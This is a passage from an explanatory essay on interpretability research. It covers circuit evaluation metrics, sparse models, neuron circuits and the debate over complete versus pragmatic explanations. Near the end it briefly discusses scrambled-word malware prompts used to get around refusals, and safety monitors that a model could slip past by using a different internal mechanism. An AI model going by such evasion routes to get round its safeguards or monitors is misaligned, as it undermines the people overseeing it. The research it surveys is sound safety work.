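Neither version checks whether the labels are right or whether the graph explains the attention patterns. The graph records what information a head moves, but not why it attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but leaves out how the model determined that 1945 was correct. This omission does not lower the scores, because frozen attention patterns do not count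 as errors.

### Training a network to have small circuits

Another way to avoid error terms is to train a network that is easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a network is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

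For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15 when they replaced everything else with averages. If this is cross-entropy loss, it corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on the training data.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes, each a single neuron or channel, and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

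Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages over all the tokens so far, and takes a high average to mean the list is nested. Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, while a flat list of the same length has 0.1. If the nested list grows to 100 tokens, its average falls to 0.02, and the network should mistake it for a flat list. Gao and colleagues found this failure both in the whole network and in ordinary models of similar ability. As with the one-layer adder and 445+555, the mechanism predicted a mistake that the task's usual inputs would not have suggested.

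In the ablation tests, the circuits could do their tasks alone, and removing them severely damaged performance. The researchers checked what individual nodes do by manually patching activations, and spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted.

This is still weaker than full causal scrubbing, which would make all the swaps the labels permit at the same time. For the quotation marks, it would take the first neuron's value from one string and the second neuron's from another string with the same kind of mark, while replacing the rest of the network with values from unrelated text. Replacing the other parts with averages doesn't test whether the circuit works when those parts carry misleading information, and misleading information damaged the adder much more than averages did.

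Gao and colleagues also describe these sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have preliminary results from training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translations between the two at each layer, but a circuit found this way describes the ordinary model only as accurately as the translations allow.

### Circuits made of neurons

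*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids special training and error terms by using the MLP neurons of an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the main task, the model has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" instead of "is" after "The parents". The measurement, m, is how much higher the model scores the right verb than the wrong one.

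Write M for the whole model, C for the circuit, M\C for everything else, and ∅ for the model with every node ablated. The two scores use averages of m over the test sentences:

- **Faithfulness:** (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))
- **Completeness:** (m(M\C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good here, unlike in an attribution graph. Suppose m is 4.2 for the whole model, 0.2 with every node ablated, 3.8 for the circuit alone and 0.6 with the circuit removed. Faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.2) / (4.2 − 0.2) = 0.90, and completeness is (0.6 − 0.2) / (4.2 − 0.2) = 0.10. The circuit alone recovers 90% of the difference in m between the fully ablated model and the whole model, and the rest of the model recovers 10% without the circuit.

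With about 200 neurons, both scores were nearly perfect on average across four kinds of sentence. The researchers chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each kind and tested them on 40 others. They found that earlier work had underestimated neurons partly because it measured the MLP layer's output, where the contributions of many neurons are already mixed. Measuring the neurons before this point made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

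The nodes in these circuits are all MLP neurons, so every test leaves the attention heads intact, and the scores do not measure whether the explanation covers them.

The two scores can also fail to reveal that a circuit omits a backup. If a network needs node A and either B1 or B2 to do a task, the circuit {A, B1} can do the whole task alone, so its faithfulness is 1. Removing that circuit leaves only B2, which can do nothing without A, so the circuit's completeness is 0. Both scores are perfect, even though the circuit omits B2. The 2022 completeness test would reveal the omission, because removing B1 disables the circuit but not the network.

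### Requiring every subset to work

Ablating everything outside a circuit at once can also miss parts that cancel each other out, like the +1 and −1 nodes in the earlier example. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a stricter requirement. For each input, every subset of the parts that includes the important ones must be enough to compute the network's output.

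Their parts are pieces of the network's weights. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ u<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + u<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + …

Each piece of a weight matrix responds to one direction in its input (v) and writes to one direction in its output (u). The pieces of each matrix, plus an extra term, add up exactly to the original weights. Training adjusts the pieces so that as few as possible are needed for each input.

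Checking every subset is impractical, because 40 unneeded pieces have about a trillion subsets. Earlier versions of the method tested random subsets. If an explanation fails only when 20 particular pieces are missing and the other 20 are present, a random subset has about a one in a trillion chance of revealing the failure. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the ablations that do the most damage, including partial ones, and train the pieces to withstand them. The search can still miss a failure, but it is a much stricter test than random sampling.

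They applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The resulting pieces often spanned several attention heads, which suggests that a whole head is sometimes the wrong unit for attention as well. They could also use the pieces to edit the weights by hand and predictably change the model's predictions about emotions.

The requirement does not rule out every kind of omission. It involves removing parts outside the circuit, whereas the 2022 completeness test removes parts inside it. If any two of the six-digit network's three borrow heads are enough, a circuit with only two of them can meet the requirement. The method looks for as few important parts as possible, so it can leave out the third head even though that head is active.

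### Whether to aim for a complete explanation

The most thorough of these explanations cover small models or very simple tasks, and researchers disagree about whether complete explanations of large models are worth pursuing. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that without an account of the weights, it is hard to edit a model precisely or predict how its algorithm will behave on unfamiliar kinds of input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

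An example from Ameisen and colleagues supports this concern. They gave Haiku a request for malware with some words scrambled, and it refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what led to the refusal. The transcoder probably does worst on text unlike its training data, which people often write when trying to get around a model's safeguards. An explanation with a good average score may therefore have its largest gaps on such text, where they matter most.

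Some recent work makes complete explanations look more achievable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers this important but rejects the claim that interpretability will soon be solved. Correct descriptions of individual neurons did not settle the dispute over group multiplication, which is another reason for caution.

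The argument for partial explanations is that they can already help with urgent problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes why their team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. They now choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and judge their progress by experiment. A commenter objects that this kind of reasoning steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their work would be useful.

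Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, but now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may reveal less. Another is that the team increasingly has to investigate real cases of unwanted behaviour, where the question is often what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult to produce, while tools that translate internal activity into text have made more progress. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

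Much of this disagreement depends on what researchers want to claim. They can judge a monitor by how often it misses known cases and how often it raises false alarms, without knowing the whole mechanism. But to claim that a model has no other route to a harmful behaviour, they must also explain the remaining parts. If a monitor detected all of 300 known cases, the calculation used earlier for the adder would put the upper limit on its miss rate at about 1.2%. That limit applies only to cases drawn from the same source, and the monitor might miss every case if a model produced the behaviour by a different mechanism.
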